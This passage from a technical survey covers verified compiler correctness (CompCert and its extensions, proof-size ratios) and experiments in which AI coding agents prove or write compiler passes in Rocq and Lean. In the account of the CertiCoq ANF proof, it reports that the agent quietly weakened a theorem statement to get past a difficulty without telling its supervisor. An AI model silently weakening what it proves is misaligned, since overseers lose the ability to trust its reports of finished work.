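If `y` is too large, the processor may still read `A[y]` before it finishes the comparison. It then discards the result, but the access to `B` has already changed the cache, and an attacker can work out `A[y]` from that. An ordinary semantics has no such step, so Patrignani and Guarnieri used a target semantics in which the processor guesses every branch wrongly, and modelled the countermeasures of several compilers in it. They proved that Intel's countermeasure prevents these leaks and that Microsoft's does not. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and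 colleagues, 2025) gives a Rocq proof that a small compiler based on passes of Jasmin preserves this stronger form of constant time. Jasmin is a compiler for cryptographic code.

### Code from other compilers

CompCert's linking theorem covers C files that CompCert itself has compiled. Most programs also call libraries produced by another compiler or written in assembly.

Suppose a pass changes the register in which a program's functions receive their first argument. It changes all the calls inside the program to match, so the forward simulation holds. The program then gives its function `compare` to the library function `qsort`, which sorts an array by calling `compare` on pairs of elements. `qsort` was compiled by GCC, so it puts the first argument in the usual register, and `compare` reads the wrong value. CompCert's semantics doesn't include such calls from outside code into the program.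 Koenig and Shao (2021) explain in *CompCertO* that it represents all external functions by a fixed parameter and assumes that they meet certain conditions.

A stronger theorem is hard to prove because modules share memory. In *Compositional CompCert*, Stewart, Beringer and colleagues point out that a stack frame can contain both the compiler's private data, such as saved register values, and local variables whose addresses the program passes to other modules. The proof has to allow outside code to change those variables but not the private data. Three extensions of CompCert handle this in different ways.

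| Extension | Description of calls between modules | Effect on the proofs of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional CompCert | As C calls, in every language | One general kind of simulation for all passes, for which its developers largely rewrote many proofs |
| CompCertM | As C calls or assembly calls | A more flexible simulation, which needs fewer changes, and a final theorem about complete programs |
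| CompCertO | In the terms of each language, from C calls to processor registers | A separate statement for each pass of how source calls correspond to compiled calls |

In CompCertO, the pass's author must prove two further things about calls. If another module calls the source function and the compiled function in corresponding ways, the two must start in corresponding states and return corresponding results. If the source program calls outside code, the compiled program must make a corresponding call and continue correctly after any corresponding result. The faulty pass above fails the first requirement, because `compare` expects its argument in a register that does not match the C calling convention.

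Most passes needed few changes. Koenig and Shao added 1,136 lines, or 3%, to the proofs of all the passes combined. The proof for constant propagation became 15 lines shorter, while the one for laying out stack frames grew by 268 lines, or 10%. The whole extension, including its general theory, came to 12,120 lines. If someone has already built the framework, an agent that adds an optimisation to such a compiler would have little extra to prove.

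### Attackers in the same program

Code from elsewhere may also be malicious. For example, a module might have a private variable `n` that starts at 0 and a single function that adds 2 to `n` and prints it. If the source language protects private variables, the module prints only even numbers, whatever other source code calls it. After compilation, an attacker can link the module with assembly code that writes 5 to the address of `n`, so that the next call prints 7.

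Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, define criteria that exclude such attacks. The one for properties of single traces, *robust trace property preservation*, is equivalent to this statement:

∀ P, C_T, t:  C_T[P↓] produces t ⟹ ∃ C_S: C_S[P] produces t

Here P is a source module, P↓ is its compiled form, and C_T is the attacker's code, which can be any target code linked with P↓. If C_T and P↓ can produce a trace t together, some source code C_S must be able to produce the same trace with P. In the example, the attacker can make the compiled module print 7, but no source code can make the source module do so, and the compiler therefore fails the criterion. Without C_T and C_S, the formula is ordinary backward simulation.

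The proof has to construct the source attacker C_S. Thibault and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for finite traces of calls and returns. The constructed code counts the events so far and produces the next one each time it regains control. This method is not enough to prove that secrets are protected, because detecting a leak requires comparing several runs. The proof then needs a single attacker that reproduces several traces, possibly with different programs. A compiler pass usually cannot meet these criteria alone, since the linker, the operating system or the processor may have to isolate the module's memory.

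### Errors in the source program

Once a source program has undefined behavior, such as writing past the end of an array, CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about what the compiled program does next. Barthe and colleagues' theorem about constant time also requires a program without undefined behavior. If an image decoder makes such a write, code elsewhere in the program that handles a secret key loses both guarantees, even if that code contains no mistake.

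One remedy is to define behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. In CompCert's semantics, for example, signed integer overflow wraps around, so a pass has to preserve the wrapped result and cannot use optimisations that assume overflow never happens.

This is hard to do for writes to arbitrary addresses, but a compiler can limit the damage. *SECOMP* (2024) presents a compiler based on CompCert for C programs divided into separate compartments. Its theorem models a compartment that has gone wrong as an attacker that can interact with the others only through their declared interfaces. The security criterion is a variant of Abate and colleagues' criterion for finite traces. With such a compiler, the decoder could still return a wrong image, but it could not read the key from another compartment's memory.

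### Threads

CompCert's languages have no threads, so its theorem allows passes that are wrong in a program with several. Suppose a pass replaces a conditional write with an unconditional one and restores the old value afterwards:

```
Source program         Output of the pass
if (c) x = 5;          t = x;
                       x = 5;
                       if (!c) x = t;
```

In a single thread, `x` ends up with the same value either way. But if `c` and `x` are 0, a second thread that prints `x` at the wrong moment will print 5, which the source program never does.

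Ševčík, Vafeiadis and colleagues extended CompCert to multithreaded programs on x86 processors. Their compiler, CompCertTSO, follows the processors' memory rules, which let a write stay in a buffer before other threads can see it. Accesses to shared memory appear as labels on a thread's steps, and the simulation has to account for them. The simulation fails for the pass above because the source program has no write that matches `x = 5` when `c` is 0.

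A thread's own code doesn't determine what another thread has written, so the proof treats a value read from shared memory as external input. Barthe and colleagues credit Ševčík and colleagues with the lemma that CompCert uses for programs that read input.

### Rules of the platform

A proof about machine code depends on a model of the machine, and the model may leave out something that affects the program. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports two examples from Axon, a compiler that an AI agent wrote and proved in Lean under Rinard's supervision.

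Axon can combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. Its semantics rounds after each operation, but the processor rounds only once, at the end. With numbers of three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 gives 0. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. A program that tests whether the result is 0 could take a different branch on the processor, although the proof is valid for the model. A more accurate model would expose the difference, and the compiler's developer would have to drop the optimisation or allow both results in the source language.

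In the other example, Axon's register allocator stored variables in a processor register called x18. macOS reserves x18 on ARM processors, so a program cannot rely on its contents. Rinard's agent found the mistake when a test program gave a different result from its reference version. The agent then added a check that stops the compiler from using x18 and two registers reserved for the linker. A proof could easily have missed the mistake, because the machine model describes the processor and not the operating system, so x18 keeps its value in the model until the program changes it.

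The model could include this rule as well. CakeML's semantics already allows memory outside the program's own region to change between instructions, and a model of macOS could treat x18 the same way. A simulation relation that kept a variable in x18 would then fail at the next instruction. But whoever writes the model has to know that x18 is reserved.

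## How much larger than the pass is its proof when people write it?

For CompCert's back end, which translates a simple intermediate language into assembly code, the verification was about six times as large as the compiler. Leroy published this count of the 2009 version, without comments and blank lines:

| Part of the back end | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler code in Rocq | 5,382 | 14% |
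| Compiler code in OCaml, without a proof | 1,045 | 3% |
| Semantics of the languages | 3,718 | 10% |
| Statements of lemmas and theorems, with supporting definitions | 7,980 | 21% |
| Proof scripts | 16,543 | 44% |
| Directives, module declarations and custom proof commands | 2,902 | 8% |

The back end took about two person-years. The first version of the whole compiler, including the translation from C, had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. Compiler code again made up 14% of the lines, semantics 10%, and the correctness proof 76%.

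*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people engineer large proofs, gives a similar share of 13% for an earlier CompCert of about 35,000 lines, and notes that this is not unusual for large proof developments. CompCert later grew to 50,000 lines and four person-years of work, according to Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler* (2011), and to about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018, according to the Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*. These rounded figures suggest that the second 50,000 lines took half as much work as the first.

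### How the count changes the ratio

Leroy's table gives very different ratios, depending on which lines count as proof and which as code:

| Counted as proof | Counted as code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All Rocq lines except compiler code | Compiler code in Rocq | 5.8 |
| Statements and proof scripts | Compiler code in Rocq | 4.6 |
| Proof scripts | Compiler code in Rocq | 3.1 |
| Proof scripts | All other Rocq lines | 0.8 |

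The last row counts lines the way `coqwc` does, the line counter that comes with Rocq. It separates proof scripts from everything else, so the compiler's code is grouped with the semantics and lemma statements. A project that reports its size this way can appear to have a much smaller proof relative to its code than one that counts the way Leroy does.

Proof-to-pass ratios from different projects would be hard to compare even if everyone counted the same way, because one line of a proof script may perform a single elementary step or call a procedure that finishes a whole case. Leroy expected his scripts to shrink significantly if Rocq offered a modern automatic solver as a proof command. The ratio also depends on how compactly the author writes the pass.

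### Single passes

In the table below, "proof" means statements and proof scripts together, except in the last row. The figures for the first eight rows come from Leroy's count.

| Pass | Code | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting machine instructions | 838 | 1,154 | 1.4 |
| Constant propagation and common subexpression elimination | 1,162 | 2,182 | 1.9 |
| Register allocation | 303 | 1,539 | 5.1 |
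| Translating structured code to RTL | 413 | 2,168 | 5.2 |
| Generating PowerPC assembly | 424 | 2,736 | 6.5 |
| Moving values between registers and the stack | 333 | 2,432 | 7.3 |
| Shortening jumps and arranging code in a line | 137 | 1,023 | 7.5 |
| Laying out stack frames | 236 | 2,311 | 9.8 |
| Inlining, added to CompCert later | about 560 | about 2,100 | 3.8 |
| CertiCoq's WebAssembly backend | about 4,000, including statements | about 13,000, scripts only | 3.3 |

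Constant propagation and common subexpression elimination (computing a repeated expression only once) share a row because Leroy did not list them separately. He says each took less than 1,500 lines of code and proof combined. The row has 3,626 lines, including directives, so it must also contain something else, probably the shared code that solves dataflow equations.

The figure for register allocation leaves out 544 lines of OCaml, which handle most of the difficult work of choosing registers. Leroy did not prove that code correct because a verified checker inspects its result. Counting those lines as part of the pass would lower the ratio from 5.1 to 1.8.

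*Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) gives the figures for inlining. *CertiCoq-Wasm* (Meier, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gives those for the last row, measured with `coqwc`. The last row is the only one with a published effort, about 21 person-months. It also covers far more than a typical CompCert pass, because the backend goes from a small functional language to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run, in one translation.

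### What makes a proof long

The size of a pass poorly predicts the size of its proof. CompCert's instruction selection has more than three times as much code as its stack-frame layout but half as much proof.

Changes to memory layout require a lot of proof. Before the compiler lays out stack frames, the semantics keeps saved registers and spilled values separate from the program's memory. Afterwards they all share one block, so the proof has to show that no write to one area damages another. Inlining is a simple idea, but its proof has the same difficulty. The source program has separate stack frames for the caller and the called function, while the compiled program has one frame for both. Monniaux and Six attribute the intricate simulation arguments in the inlining proof to this merging.

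A pass also takes more work when its source and target languages differ more, though some of that work is repetitive. Leroy describes generating PowerPC code as conceptually simple, but at 3,331 lines in total it is the largest of his translation passes. Each kind of instruction needs its own case in the definitions and another in the proof.

The source and target languages of CertiCoq's backend differ more. The source language has structured values such as lists, whereas WebAssembly programs store their data in an array of bytes. Meier and colleagues therefore had to define which bytes represent which value, and prove that the program never overwrites them while it still needs them. They made this easier by leaving out garbage collection, the automatic reuse of memory that a program no longer needs, so a value stays where it is until the program ends. As a result, a program that uses a lot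 of memory can run out of it, which their theorem explicitly allows.

Dataflow analyses have a low ratio in Leroy's table, partly because the analysis itself takes a lot of code. The optimisation that uses it often replaces one instruction with another, so the lock-step diagram is enough. The proof becomes harder if the author has to reason about how a fact persists through a whole loop. Monniaux and Six avoided this for loop-invariant code motion, an optimisation that stops a loop from recomputing a value that never changes. They split it into two simpler passes. Take this loop, in which `a * b` is the same every time:

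```c
while (i < n) { s = s + a * b; i = i + 1; }
```

The first pass copies one iteration in front of the loop:

```c
if (i < n) {
  s = s + a * b; i = i + 1;
  while (i < n) { s = s + a * b; i = i + 1; }
}
```

Common subexpression elimination then detects that the program computed `a * b` before entering the loop, so the loop can reuse the result. CompCert's existing version could not do this because it discards its facts about earlier computations wherever two paths through the program meet, as they do at the start of a loop. Monniaux and Six wrote a stronger version. Both passes have lock-step proofs, and neither proof involves moving code out of a loop. Together, the passes made compiled programs 10% to 20% faster on average, depending on the processor.

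They even made a separate pass for replacing `x := x` with a no-op. CompCert stores the values of variables in a tree, and writing back a value that is already there can produce a tree with the same contents but a different internal structure. The proof for `x := x` therefore needs a looser notion of equality between states. Using that notion in the main proof would have complicated all of it for one small clean-up.

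### The first pass and the next one

Much of CompCert does not belong to any single pass. Leroy's totals for the back end, including directives and OCaml code, divide as follows:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Shared libraries, including machine arithmetic and the memory model | 9,399 |
| Semantics of eight languages | 5,192 |
| Calling conventions and compiler driver | 1,580 |
| The passes themselves | 21,399 |

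Suppose someone wants to verify one optimisation within RTL that needs 1,500 lines for code and proof, Leroy's upper limit for constant propagation. If nothing else exists yet, the author also needs the shared libraries and the 732 lines that define RTL:

9,399 + 732 + 1,500 = 11,631 lines

Adding the same optimisation to the finished compiler takes only the 1,500 lines, so the first pass requires almost eight times as many lines as the next one. Spread over ten such passes, the initial work adds about 1,000 lines to each. This calculation somewhat overstates the work needed to start from nothing, since a single pass would not use every lemma in the libraries.

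Converting lines into time is less reliable. Leroy's back end grew by about 1,600 lines per person-month, which would make the 1,500-line optimisation about a month's work. At Meier and colleagues' rate of about 800 lines per person-month, it would take nearly two months. They used an existing WebAssembly semantics, WasmCert, instead of writing their own, but they had to correct it because it treated shifts by large amounts as C does rather than as WebAssembly does.

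Reusing an entire existing compiler can save even more work. Barrière and colleagues built a verified just-in-time compiler, which translates parts of a program while the program is running. They wrote about 15,000 lines of Rocq and reused more than 160,000 from CompCert without changing any existing proof. However, CompCert's theorem covers complete programs, whereas a just-in-time compiler translates one function at a time, so they added three axioms to connect the two. A maintainer would have to review these by hand, since Rocq's kernel accepts axioms without proof.

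### When the compiler changes

A proof can stop working even if nobody has changed the pass it verifies. Monniaux and Six list new versions of Rocq, new processor architectures and changes to CompCert's internals as common causes, and they consider this a strong reason to keep proofs short. Old proof scripts are also hard to read and repair because they list commands but not the intermediate goals, so a person usually has to replay a script in Rocq to see what each command was supposed to achieve.

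Leroy initially feared that a change to the semantics would force him to rewrite many proofs. CompCert's original semantics treated a function call as one large step, and under it the theorem covered only programs that terminate. When Leroy replaced it with the present small-step semantics, he kept large parts of the development because he had carefully divided the proofs into separate lemmas. A lemma about 32-bit addition, for instance, doesn't depend on how the semantics treats function calls.

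When Leroy ported CompCert from PowerPC to ARM processors, 76% of the original lines did not depend on the processor. The port added 8,800 lines and took about three weeks, plus three more to separate the processor-specific parts cleanly. At the back end's average rate, 8,800 new lines would have taken more than five months, so much of the new material probably followed the PowerPC version closely. The port also required changes beyond the last pass. ARM has fewer registers, so Leroy had to reserve fewer of them for temporary values and adjust the pass that moves values to and from the stack. He could not support the standard ARM calling convention because it passes a floating-point number in two integer registers, which CompCert's model of values could not represent.

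Strengthening the theorem can also require new work on every pass. *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) extends CompCertO with a simpler theorem about separately compiled modules. The extension took about seven person-months and 18,300 lines. Only 3,000 of those lines were for the compiler passes, and most of the rest were for general theory and example programs. According to the paper, adding passes can also become more work because CompCertM's theorem about modules uses nine separate relations, six of them for compiler passes, and this number can grow as developers add more passes.

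Counting changed lines can badly underestimate the work of repairing a proof. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* describes how the Bedrock2 developers extended their proofs to cover constant time. In the proofs of four passes, they added 216 lines to the original 2,876 and deleted 238, which left the proofs slightly shorter. These edits took months, and most of that work is missing from the count because the developers tried three approaches to the proof, each taking a similar amount of effort.

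## Can an AI prove a given pass correct?

The proof of a compiler pass consists of many lemmas, and researchers first tested AI systems on these lemmas one at a time. In 2020 Proverbot9001, a system in which a neural network suggests the next proof command, proved 19.4% of 501 CompCert theorems. In 2024 COPRA, which uses a large language model, proved 48.3% of 118 of those theorems. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, collect these results and argue that the designers limited such systems by prescribing how to build a proof.

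Kan and colleagues instead gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent could read the project's files and write a proof by any method. If Rocq rejected the proof, the agent received the error and the open goal and tried again, up to 30 times. In about 380 hours, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt.

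### What the scores on single lemmas measure

| System | Year | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 from CoqStoq | 32.0% |
| Hand-built agent with GPT-4.1 | 2026 | 150 from IMM | 53% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 100 from CoqStoq | 94.7% of single attempts |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 4,257 from Iris | 100%, with retries |

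CoqStoq is a collection of theorems from open-source Rocq projects, including CompCert. IMM is a project about how processors order memory accesses. The rows differ in the theorems tested and the number of attempts allowed, so the table shows only a rough trend.

Theorems with longer proofs are harder for agents to prove. *ROCQSMITH* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent with GPT-4.1 proved 72% of the theorems whose human proofs have at most four commands, but only 32% of those with nine to twenty. The Codex result comes from *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), where 89 of the 100 human proofs have at most thirty steps. Zhou and colleagues' own agent still proved 9 of the 11 theorems with longer proofs when it had ten attempts at each, though single attempts failed more often on these than on the other 89.

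Models may have seen the human proofs during training, since most of these projects are public, but memory alone cannot explain all of their successes. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also tested their model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project that appeared a month after the model's release. Claude Code with this model succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on Parcas, compared with 85.7% on the older theorems. Kan and colleagues gave their agent 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from Iris to Lean, and it proved them all.

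Agents still fail to prove some lemmas. *ProofCoder* (2026) tests them on lemmas that arise in verifying C programs, such as a lemma that a loop keeps a certain condition true. With the newer model GPT-6 Sol, its best agent proved 60% of 80 lemmas from the Verker collection.

These benchmarks also leave out much of the work of proving a new pass correct. Human experts had already found the right statement for each lemma and knew it was provable. For a new pass, someone first has to find a simulation relation and work out which lemmas the proof needs, and some of the first guesses will be false.

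### A proof for CertiCoq's normal-form pass

Paraskevopoulou's experiment included this work. CertiCoq can name a program's intermediate results using either administrative normal form (ANF), the form in which the clock argument failed, or continuation-passing style (CPS). In CPS, every function takes an extra argument *k*, a function to which it passes its result.

Human experts took several months to prove the CPS pass correct and published the proof in 2021. An attempt to prove the ANF pass correct by hand stopped after about 1,200 lines. In early 2026, Paraskevopoulou told Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to prove the ANF pass correct by adapting the CPS proof.

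The CPS proof needed a new technique because an obvious simulation relation is too strict. Suppose `f(1 + 2)` takes a step to `f(3)` in the source program, and the relation requires the compiled program to be exactly the translation of the source program. Simplified, the compiled program then has to get from the first of these lines to the last:

```
let m = f in let n = 1 + 2 in m(n, k)    translation of f(1 + 2)
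let n = 1 + 2 in f(n, k)                 after one step
let n = 3 in f(n, k)                     after two steps
let m = f in let n = 3 in m(n, k)        translation of f(3)
```

It reaches the third line but never the fourth, because it would have to undo the step that replaced `m` with `f`.

A logical relation avoids this by comparing what programs compute rather than how they are written. A program e₁ is related to e₂ if

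∀ r₁, e₁ ⇓ r₁ ⟹ ∃ r₂, e₂ ⇓ r₂ and r₁ is related to r₂

where e ⇓ r means that e evaluates to the result r. Two pieces of data are related if they have the same outermost constructor, such as "pair", and related parts. Two functions are related if they return related results whenever they receive related arguments.

The definition for functions would be circular without a number called the step index, because a function in this language can receive itself as an argument. Two functions are related at k if, for every i smaller than k, arguments related at i make their bodies related at i. Every call uses a smaller number, so the index eventually reaches zero.

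In the example, all four lines compute the same result, so each is related to the next. The relation is transitive, so the translation of `f(1 + 2)` is related to the translation of `f(3)` without any step backwards. The relation also doesn't depend on variable names, which helps because the pass generates new names that may differ each time it translates an expression.

The theorem for the ANF pass uses the same relation. The pass translates a source expression into code C that computes its value and stores it in a variable x. The theorem states that if the expression evaluates to v, then for any remaining program K, running K with x already set to the translation of v is related to running C followed by K.

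The theorem has to hold for any remaining program K so that the proof can put pieces of code together. When the source program computes e₁ and then e₂, the code for e₁ is followed by the code for e₂, so the proof applies the theorem to e₁ with a K that begins with the code for e₂. The agent's first version of the theorem had no K, and the agent corrected the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

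### How the agent and the expert divided the work

The finished ANF proof is 47% longer than its template:

| Part of the proof | CPS, lines | ANF, lines |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of meaning | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| Independence from the choice of new names | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| Agreement between the executable pass and its description in the proof | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about whole programs and separate compilation | 428 | 250 |
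| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

Paraskevopoulou's preprint gives about 96 hours for the whole development. The abstract of the published version, which calls the compiler by its new name, CertiRocq, gives 94.5 hours and counts about 6,000 lines for the ANF proof against 4,200. The preprint's introduction also uses these figures. On either count, the ANF proof is more than 40% longer. Some of the extra length comes from the pieces of code that the ANF theorem has to track, and Paraskevopoulou suspects that the agent also writes more verbosely than a person. Kan and colleagues saw similar verbosity in Iris, where their agent's first proof of one lemma handled a series of easy cases one by one, while the human proof closed them all with a single command. They had another agent shorten such proofs.

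According to the logs of the ANF project, Paraskevopoulou wrote 114 prompts and the agent took 6,538 actions, including 872 runs of Rocq or the build system. Paraskevopoulou often used a prompt only to choose the next task or tell the agent to continue, and the agent sometimes worked for hours without supervision. It set up the thirteen cases of the main theorem, left holes in the proof where it could not yet finish, and stated its own helper lemmas.

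A few prompts supplied mathematical ideas. For example, both parts of `pair(a, a)` translate to the same variable, so the compiled program has one value where the source evaluation produced two. Paraskevopoulou suggested proving that the two source values must be equal, then using the lemmas about variable names to relate their compiled forms. In the last two unproved parts of the main proof, the agent had wrongly assumed that certain variables were always different. It understood the mistake and repaired the proof.

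The agent stalled at three points:

- **The abandoned manual proof.** Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to complete the 1,200 lines. It made some progress and then kept repeating similar failed attempts, so she started again from nothing with the CPS proof as the model.
- **The executable pass.** This part was conceptually the simplest and the most similar to its CPS counterpart. The agent copied the CPS proof and tried to remove the errors one by one, which took 132 compilation runs. Paraskevopoulou finally corrected two proof commands by hand. She thinks her prompt may have contributed, because it asked for a similar file and not for an adaptation.
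- **Programs that run forever.** Here the clock argument from the CPS proof fails. The agent first weakened a statement to get past the problem, without reporting it, and only later found the counterexample.

The longer ANF proof therefore establishes less than its template, which also covers programs that run forever.

Better tools might have saved some of this time. The agent saw Rocq's error messages but not the goal and assumptions at the point of failure, and it had to recompile the whole file after each change. In Zhou and colleagues' own agent, adding the goal and assumptions to the error messages reduced the average time per theorem by 27% but raised the share of successful attempts only from 88.0% to 90.9%.

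The comparison between 96 hours and several months is rough. The months spent on the CPS proof include the time needed to invent the technique, which the agent was given. Paraskevopoulou also did not record how much of her own time she spent on the ANF proof. In her blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), she calls the two proofs comparable.

People and AI divided the work similarly in another large proof. The organisation behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026) describes how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of the smart-contract language Move, which controls how programs use references to data. Using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Reasoning about function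 calls alone took two days.

### An unfinished proof for a JavaScript compiler

In March and April 2026, the research organisation Basis made a more ambitious attempt, in which four agents worked for 14 days on VerifiedJS, a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly with proofs in Lean. They produced 93,516 lines of Lean and a compiler that ran. The proofs still had 14 holes, most of them in the conversion to ANF and the closure conversion pass.

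Closure conversion deals with functions that use variables of a surrounding function:

```javascript
function add(a) {
  return function (b) { return a + b; };
}
```

A WebAssembly function cannot refer to another function's local variables. The pass therefore stores `a` in a record and gives the record to the inner function as an extra argument. A function value in the source program then corresponds to a function and a record in the compiled program, so a relation that requires equal variable values is too strict.

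*VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard* (2026), a snapshot from 19 March, shows that at the beginning every pass had some code, but only the optimiser, which returned programs unchanged, had a finished correctness proof. One intermediate language had an interpreter but no semantics for a proof to use, so nobody could yet state a simulation theorem for the passes on either side of it.

The compiler also had faults. Simple arithmetic programs ran, but programs with function definitions did not, and a constant such as 1.5 could turn into 0. These faults came first on the task list, followed by missing language features and then proofs. The agents' names, `jsspec`, `wasmspec`, `proof` and `supervisor`, suggest that two of the four worked on defining the languages.

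The dashboard showed 12 holes at that point, two fewer than at the end. The count is a poor measure of progress, because one hole can replace the proof of a whole theorem or of a single case, and each new theorem an agent states adds a hole until the agent proves it. Having only 14 holes in more than 90,000 lines also doesn't mean the proof is almost finished. A hole may contain a false claim, as the last two in Paraskevopoulou's main proof did, and repairing it may require changes elsewhere. Lean cannot verify a theorem that depends on a hole until someone fills the hole.

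### Conditions that may explain the difference

Both projects included a conversion to ANF, but only the CertiCoq agent finished proving it correct. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a third, smaller project, in which ten agents built a small language called Radix in one weekend, with an interpreter and five verified optimisations. The result had 52 theorems, about 7,400 lines of Lean and no holes. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote none of the code. When one agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation of a proof command, and it then continued.

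| | CertiCoq's ANF pass | VerifiedJS | Radix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | Small functional language | JavaScript | Small language built by the agents |
| Semantics at the start | Complete, with other proofs already using it | Incomplete | None |
| Related proof as a template | The CPS pass | None in the project | None reported |
| Guidance | 114 prompts from an expert | A supervising agent | Hints from an expert |
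| Task | One pass | A whole compiler | A language and five optimisations |
| Outcome | Complete for terminating programs | 14 holes | No holes |

The CertiCoq agent had a template, a finished semantics, an expert to guide it and a small source language. The VerifiedJS agents were worse off in all four respects, so comparing the two cases cannot show which condition mattered most. JavaScript alone might explain the difference, because its functions can throw exceptions and change variables and objects that other functions also use. A relation between source and compiled states therefore has to cover far more than it does for CertiCoq's source language.

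Radix suggests that agents can manage without a template or an existing semantics if the language is small. But agents that design their own language can also make it easy to reason about, which the author of a pass for C or JavaScript cannot do.

The CertiCoq project offers a closer comparison, because the model, the languages and the expert stayed the same. The agent failed to complete the abandoned proof but succeeded when it followed the structure of the CPS proof from the beginning. However, it had the most trouble adapting the part most similar to the CPS proof. This suggests that the CPS proof was more useful as a plan than as text to copy, although the abandoned proof may just have been a bad starting point.

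Two further experiments could separate the conditions better. One would repeat the ANF proof with the same model and expert but without access to the CPS files. The other would give the VerifiedJS agents a finished semantics and a closure-conversion proof for another language, and change nothing else.

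## Can an AI write a new pass and its proof together?

The agent in the CertiCoq project proved an existing pass correct. An agent that also writes the pass has to decide what the pass should do, and it can change the pass when the proof gets difficult. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can do a simpler version of this task, replacing a Lean function with a faster one and proving the two equivalent. This is simpler because the proof concerns one function, whereas the proof of a pass has to cover every program the pass may receive.

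The best evidence for compiler passes comes from CompCert4Lean. Wang and colleagues used agents to port CompCert to Lean, then asked three models to improve both the original and the port.

### Porting CompCert to Lean

One of the paper's authors directed the port from 11 August to 24 September 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, for the last week, on its successor GPT-6 Astra. Rocq and Lean differ too much to translate proofs line by line, so the agents had to rebuild them. They also had to change some definitions. For example, Lean lacks the kind of infinite data structure that CompCert uses for infinite traces, so the agents represented each infinite trace as a function that returns the event at each position.

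The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared the translations with the originals. This produced a list of 4,908 proof obligations, of which 4,738 were open. Agents then worked on the open obligations in parallel, taking up to four related ones at a time. They had proved 90% of the open obligations when the expert stopped the automatic runs, and they proved the remaining 471 in sessions that the expert guided.

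A few obligations were false because of mistakes in the translation. In one case, converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. The agents proved that four statements about such conversions were false and repaired the definition.

The finished port has 391,963 lines of Lean, compared with 149,038 in the corresponding Rocq files. The recorded work used 83.5 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), mostly text that the agents reread from a cache. Only 288 million were output. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical questions, and only three proposed a technical solution. An agent corrected one of those three.

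The result closely matches the original. For 18,807 test programs, both compilers produced identical RTL code after each of nine stages. But the agents had a human-written proof to follow for almost everything, so the port mainly shows that they can adapt proofs on a very large scale.

### Six optimisation campaigns

To test whether agents could go beyond existing proofs, Wang and colleagues gave each model, including DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, 24 active hours with the Rocq version and 24 with the Lean version. The agent had to make compiled programs faster while keeping the theorem about the whole compiler and staying within limits on compilation time.

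The table compares each final compiler with the original CompCert. SPEC is a standard collection of larger benchmark programs.

| Model and version | New proved passes | Lines changed | Runtime, 29 small programs | Runtime, 10 SPEC inputs | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Rocq | 0 | 252 | −2.3% | −2.2% | × 1.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Lean | 3 | 2,833 | −11.7% | −6.9% | × 2.05 |
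| DeepSeek, Rocq | 0 | 128 | −0.8% | −2.3% | × 1.06 |
| DeepSeek, Lean | 0 | 136 | −5.0% | −8.9% | × 1.87 |
| Kimi, Rocq | 0 | 27 | −0.6% | −1.9% | × 1.05 |
| Kimi, Lean | 0 | 23 | −2.3% | −1.5% | × 2.00 |

Only Astra added new passes with proofs, and only in Lean. It chose, wrote and proved path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling without human input during the campaign. In the other five campaigns, the agents mostly adjusted how existing passes make decisions, such as which function calls to inline. This takes much less work because the existing proofs still apply.

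### One proof for two passes

Path splitting and loop unrolling both copy code, and Astra proved them correct with a single simulation. Path splitting helps when two paths through a program meet and the compiler would have to forget what it knows about one of them:

```
Source program                After path splitting
1: c := read(),  then 2       1: c := read(),  then 2
2: if c then 3 else 4         2: if c then 3 else 4
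3: x := 3,       then 5       3: x := 3,       then 5
4: x := read(),  then 5       4: x := read(),  then 9
5: y := x * 4,   then 6       5: y := x * 4,   then 6
                              9: y := x * 4,   then 6
6: return y                   6: return y
```

In the source program, `x` may have any value at instruction 5. After the split, only the path through instruction 3 reaches instruction 5, and the other path uses the copy at instruction 9. `x` is therefore always 3 at instruction 5, so constant propagation can replace the multiplication with `y := 12`.

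Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop so that later passes can optimise successive iterations together. With two copies, the loop `while (i < n) { s = s + i; i = i + 1; }` becomes:

```c
while (i < n) {
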